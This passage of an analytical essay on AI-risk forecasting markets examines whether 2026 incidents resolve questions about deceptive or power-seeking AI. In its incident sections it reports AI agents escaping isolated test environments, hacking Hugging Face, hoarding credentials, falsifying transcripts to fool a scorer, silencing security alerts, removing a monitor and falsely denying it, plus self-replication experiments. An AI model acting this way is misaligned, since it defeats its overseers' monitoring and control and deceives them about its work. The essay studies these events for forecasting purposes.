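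Traders on Manifold have little reason to correct incoherent prices because these markets take so long to resolve. Suppose a trader is sure that AI won't cause extinction and sees the CX30 branch at 34%. Betting against it costs 66 units and returns 100 in about 75 years, or roughly 0.6% a year. At a price of 8%, the return is about 0.1% a year. The trader could easily do better in a market that closes next month. A trader who expects extinction has no profitable bet at all.

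### Branches that select unusual worlds

Metaculus says that a good pair may link a cause to its effect, or two events that some other factor makes likely. It also hopes that pairs will help people "understand the impact of particular events and policy decisions", but a pair alone cannot show impact. Manifold's prices for ZA50 put the danger at 45% if a power-seeking AI is shut down and 13% if not. The sensible reading is that shutdowns happen in worlds where AI systems seek power, not that shutdowns increase the danger and developers should leave such systems running.

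Some of the sixteenfold gap between 66% and 4% must arise because governments are more likely to respond well to a catastrophe when the system that caused it was weak enough to contain. An adequate response presumably also helps, which makes this gap easier to misread, and the prices don't show how much of it is due to each effect.

The condition here also overlaps with the ultimate question. If AI wiped out humanity in 2045, it would have killed more than a million people without an adequate response. No panel would exist to judge the response, but a trader using common sense would still count it as insufficient. Part of the 66% may therefore reflect scenarios in which the incident is the extinction itself.

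### Proposed remedies

The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100* is designed to get around the problem that nobody can collect on a correct bet on extinction. Its creator promises to poll philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. A trader who thinks the danger was real can therefore profit even if humanity survives. The price was 38%, from 17 traders. But everyone polled will know that the catastrophe didn't happen, and may set the probability too low as a result. Traders also still have to wait until 2100 to be paid, and one user asked how the market would resolve if its creator was dead by then.

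Choosing a child question that resolves sooner shortens the wait. Whether governments respond adequately to a disaster that kills a million people will be known within a few years of it, when forecasters can still collect their points. But this forecast is not directly about extinction. Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's answers, would keep extinction as the subject. It could also reward forecasts on both branches within days, including the branch that Metaculus would later annul.

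Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a repost of the essay on conditional forecasting discussed earlier, would rely less on markets for questions like these. The essay ranks subjects by predictability, with weather near the top because people understand how it works, elections in the middle, and new technologies at the bottom because experts disagree even about what causes what. Averaging many quick forecasts works well enough for elections. For new technologies, Molly thinks it is worth paying for slower work in which people spell out their reasoning and compare it with someone else's. If the answers conflict, an interviewer can ask what changed the person's mind, which is impossible when the only record is a price set by two traders.

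McCaslin and colleagues suggest that platforms could find better questions by calculating value of information themselves, letting users sort questions by it, and rewarding people who write informative ones. Language models may also help. At Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, Molly and Rajashree Agrawal had half the people in a room write crux questions and the other half judge them by forecasting. They mixed in questions from a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained for the task, without telling the judges which were which. The model's questions scored higher on average, but the contest was very small and its example topic was same-sex marriage in 2050.

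## Which of the events have happened, and whether estimates moved

Most of the incident questions have deadlines in 2030 or later, but a question can resolve "yes" at any time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its internal monitoring, and Anthropic published experiments on AI systems that copy themselves.

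Only a question's organisers, or a platform or panel acting for them, can resolve it officially, but anyone can compare the criteria with the public evidence. By that comparison, the event in the deceptive AI question (ZD30) has very probably happened, and the one in the shutdown question (ZA50) probably has. The evaluator's finding from the 2023 debate has not occurred, though it looks much closer than most skeptics expected.

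### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got online, and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

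Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The details are therefore less certain than the overall findings.

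Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the answers the test required, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort didn't help them.

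Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information for the group. That looks a lot like instrumental convergence, which the concerned group in the 2023 debate considered likely, although the agents' final goal was only to pass a test. Other agents noted that the hacking was unethical and declined to take part.

### Deceptive AI by 2030 (ZD30)

ZD30 has three clauses, and the easiest to satisfy requires only that a top laboratory publicly report deceptive behaviour in one of its own state-of-the-art systems.

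OpenAI published something close to this on 20 October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes the two incidents. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching a chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent migrating a program had removed its monitoring, then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor".

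The agent's false statement about its own work may have been a mistake rather than deception. OpenAI suggests that the behaviour could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, though it has no "satisfying explanation" yet. However, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them. The clause also requires a state-of-the-art system, and ABC News does not name the models.

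The inquiry clause fits better because it requires an inquiry to report only that the AI may have deceived its developers or the people deploying it. Even passive concealment counts, and the AI needn't be the laboratory's best. The October incidents happened during internal coding tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), so the misinformed user presumably worked for OpenAI. A strict judge might still insist on the word "deceptive", but a false denial about removing a safety monitor seems enough to satisfy "may have".

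The July break-in offers more evidence of concealment. The agents researched how to falsify or delete the transcripts of their own work, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but developers also rely on these transcripts to find out what happened. The clause requires an inquiry by a company, a government or an independent regulator, and METR is none of these. However, OpenAI invited METR in and drew on its findings, so a judge could treat METR's work as part of the company's own inquiry.

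The damage clause is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in surely cost more than $10,000, at least if investigations count, since METR alone used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. But a panel of experts must also conclude that the AI was hiding its plans from human observers, and the concealment METR documented was aimed at software.

Other findings match ZD30 less closely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities, which would mislead outsiders rather than developers. The report also came from a government body rather than from the laboratory itself.

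Anthropic has also run simulations on leading models from six companies, including its own, to see whether they would act against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker. If it reported that one of its best models had misled that coworker, the report would satisfy the public-report clause, even though nothing had happened outside a simulation. Because the clause is so easy to satisfy, the experts' 66% estimate for a "yes" by 2030 looks too low. An earlier report may well have satisfied ZD30 before October 2026, which makes it hard to choose a date from which to measure people's reactions.

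### Shutdown after power-seeking by 2050 (ZA50)

| What ZA50 requires | The July 2026 incident | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI autonomously shows power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own | Yes |
| The AI cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI gives no cost, but compares the main model's scale to that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its leading models | Almost certainly |
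| Its developers then try to disable or destroy it | OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the main model's weights | Probably |

The last row is the most debatable. Stopping a test run ends the work of particular agents, and every run ends eventually. Quarantining the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, goes further, because nobody can run the model without them. ZA50 requires an attempt to "disable or destroy", and disabling something needn't be permanent. Engineers who lock a machine after an accident have disabled it, even if they plan to repair it. The quarantine can therefore count even if OpenAI meant it to be temporary, though a sceptical judge could call it a way of preserving evidence.

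OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These pauses were bigger sacrifices than restricting access to one research model, but they don't help resolve ZA50, which is about disabling the system that misbehaved.

*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes an earlier, weaker case, quoting OpenAI's account of an internal model that had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods. After seeing "unwanted behavior" in limited internal use, the company paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. If a temporary pause counts as disabling, ZA50 may have come true before the break-in.

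The interviewee behind ZA50 imagined a conflict that forces people to shut an AI down. July's events partly fit that description. After OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system that the agents were misusing, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. But OpenAI doesn't describe them resisting when it stopped the runs on 19 July, so someone who pictured an AI fighting to stay switched on would have less reason to update than a "yes" answer alone would imply.

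The stricter version of the question from the 2023 debate has the same answer. If ZA50 has come true, the experts in the interview study can no longer be reassured by a future without any such shutdown.

Two other questions from the 2023 debate came close to being met, but on this evidence they remain unmet. The power-seeking question required a model to show that it could deceive human experts for a sustained period. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders handling the security problem in July didn't grasp its significance because people failed to communicate. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so the agents don't seem to have been especially good at hiding it.

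The instrumental convergence question needs four peer-reviewed examples from different domains. A company's account of one incident isn't peer-reviewed, however striking it is.

### The evaluator's finding

The evaluator question from the 2023 debate resolves "yes" only if METR or a similar project finds that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation.

Anthropic came closest to this in October 2026, when its researchers tested whether AI models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without human help. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that fairly small models could carry out the many steps involved, though with difficulty. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic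 thought small models might be months away from doing this on commercial products such as smart ovens.

This is partial evidence of the first two abilities. A model that takes over a device gains computing power, and July's agents had already obtained credentials and control of servers. But the criteria require real-world conditions or a close simulation, and removing security steps makes a test less realistic. On deactivation, ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". That is a prediction about a future system, and the question requires a finding about present ones. Someone would also have to decide whether an AI developer's own research team counts as a project with aims like METR's.

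One objection to this question had been that escaping control would be very hard because the most advanced models need specialised hardware. A small model that spreads through household devices would not need that hardware. But the question asks about "state-of-the-art" models, so it could remain unresolved even if a small model were copying itself around the world.

The behavior of the July agents also fits poorly with the view of Ume, the concerned participant who expected dangerous systems to be good at hiding their abilities. They could break into two companies' systems, but they falsified only small parts of their records and left behind a lot of incriminating reasoning.

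With four years left, the median skeptic's 1% chance of a "yes" looks much too low. The concerned group's 25% was closer but may also be too low.

### Deaths and damage

The break-in does not appear to meet the criteria in the questions about large disasters. OpenAI mentions no deaths in its account. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or the availability of its products.

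OpenAI says its response came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If delayed research counts as damage, the total could be large, though the company gives no figure. The 2023 warning-shot questions require at least $1 billion of damage within three days, and these costs built up over weeks. The interview question PV50 allows a whole year for damage of more than $1 billion, so it would matter there whether a company's decision to pause its own work counts as harm caused by the AI, though the more natural reading is that it doesn't.

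Military uses of AI are harder to classify. The role of AI in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. The 2023 questions require 10,000 deaths, more than an attack on one school could cause, so the strike would not count whatever AI contributed. PV50 requires only 100 deaths, but an AI system must be the cause, and later analyses must not attribute the incident entirely to human error or malice. If software proposes a target from outdated information and an officer approves it without checking, an inquiry could reasonably blame the software, the information or the approval, because each may have been necessary for the deaths.

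McCaslin and colleagues limited ZD40, the interview question about accidental harm, to AI systems that are "privately developed and deployed". If an army uses a contractor's software, even a thousand accidental deaths might not count, because a government deployed the system. PV50 also has a second condition, about whether researchers can understand the largest models, so an accident alone could not resolve it.

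### What the published forecasts can show

To see whether the break-in changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk, we would need forecasts from before and after OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major AI risks took place in May and June, so it can serve only as a baseline.

The Metaculus forecast for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people rose from 1% to 2% between January and October 2025, but this was long before the break-in. The number of forecasters also grew, so the newcomers may have raised the median without anyone changing their mind. Because the forecasts are rounded, the actual rise could have been from 1.4% to 1.6% or from 0.6% to 2.4%.

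McCaslin and colleagues suggested follow-up surveys starting in 2030. That timing suits questions that resolve "no", because nobody can be sure of a "no" until the deadline. When an event happens in 2026, though, it would be better to survey forecasters within weeks, before four more years of news also affect their estimates.

People described the break-in in strong terms. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and a source told Axios that it had started a broader shift in how AI laboratories think about building larger models safely. The subtitle of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

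These reactions are poor evidence about the average forecaster, since people who have changed their minds have more reason to write about it. People may also react strongly but change their estimates only slightly. The experts in the interview study were already very worried and mostly expected deceptive AI by 2030, so one of them could be horrified by the news and still raise a 17% estimate by only a point or two. OpenAI's decision to pause training is stronger evidence because it was expensive, but it reflects the company's view of near-term accidents, which is very different from a forecast for 2100.

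### Comparing a reaction with the prediction

In 2023, the superforecasters' average prediction was that a "yes" on ZD30 would multiply their estimates by 3.2. The experts' average was 1.1. It's tempting to apply the first factor to the superforecasters' mean estimate of 0.25% and look for a rise to 0.8%, but this doesn't work. If p is each person's starting estimate and r is the factor by which that person would multiply it, then

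mean(r × p) = mean(r) × mean(p) + cov(r, p)

where cov(r, p) is the covariance, which is negative when people with low estimates tend to have large factors. The ceiling on conditional forecasts makes this likely, because only people who start low have room for very large factors. An invented pair of forecasters shows how much it can matter:

| | Estimate before | Factor | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
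| First forecaster | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Average | 0.505% | 5.5 | 0.55% |

Multiplying the average factor by the average starting estimate gives 2.8%, about five times the group's true average afterwards. That average would be only 9% higher than the starting one.

A single forecaster couldn't consistently hold the survey's average estimates either. Someone who gave ZD30 a 32% chance and expected their estimate to rise 3.2-fold if it happened would need that estimate to fall slightly below zero if it didn't.

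McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the averages to draw their diagram of the experts' updates, because different experts had answered different questions. They warn in a footnote that average relative updates can tell "a quite different story" from the value-of-information scores. The experts' rise from 17% to about 24% after a power-seeking shutdown is therefore only a rough guide. A proper test would compare each participant's new estimate with their own prediction before averaging the results.

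#### Choosing a starting date

Forecasters may update before an event happens, as they see it coming. Suppose that in July 2023 a superforecaster puts extinction at 0.25%, gives ZD30 a 32% chance, and expects to move to 0.5% if it happens. The formula from the first section gives 0.13% if it doesn't. By early October 2026, after a summer of alarming reports, the forecaster thinks ZD30 is 90% likely. Their estimate should now be

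0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 0.13% ≈ 0.46%

The forecaster's estimate reaches 0.5% when OpenAI's report settles the matter. That is double the 2023 estimate, exactly as predicted, but a survey in the weeks before and after the report would find a rise of only about 8%.

A 2023 baseline captures the whole update, but it also captures the effects of everything else that has happened since. Axios mentions the Hugging Face attack alongside news that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus. The virus is more relevant to the interview study's question about extinction-level pathogens, where a "yes" would have nearly doubled the superforecasters' estimates on average. AI has also become much more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without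 step-by-step human guidance. A superforecaster's estimate could therefore have tripled since 2023 for reasons unrelated to deceptive AI.

An increase in reported incidents may also reflect better reporting. METR has documented dozens of further cases across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such incidents systematically, as The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes. If they do, known incidents will increase even if their systems behave no worse.

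A small reaction would not necessarily prove the prediction wrong either. In 2023, participants' forecasts had to cover every way ZD30 might come true, from a mild laboratory result to a costly accident. According to Reuters, OpenAI did not consider the October incidents its most severe. A participant who had mostly imagined something worse could reasonably change their estimate less than they had predicted.

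The institute surveys experts repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Asking them about extinction at short intervals could help show when their estimates changed, but the institute would still need to ask them why.

#### How people responded

Each participant's conditional forecast also included a guess about how people would react. James, the skeptic who compared society to an immune system, expected people to contain the danger once something bad happened. The record for 2026 is mixed. OpenAI missed the early signs in May and resumed its tests in July after repairing the affected system. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

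After that, the response was much stronger. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which its more capable models can use software tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Yet within weeks of OpenAI announcing these measures, one agent had silenced alerts to the security team and another had removed a monitor.

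James could cite the safeguards that followed the break-in, and a concerned forecaster could cite the agents that weakened monitoring in October. If one lowered their estimate and the other raised theirs, the average might hardly move, even though the incidents had changed both people's minds.
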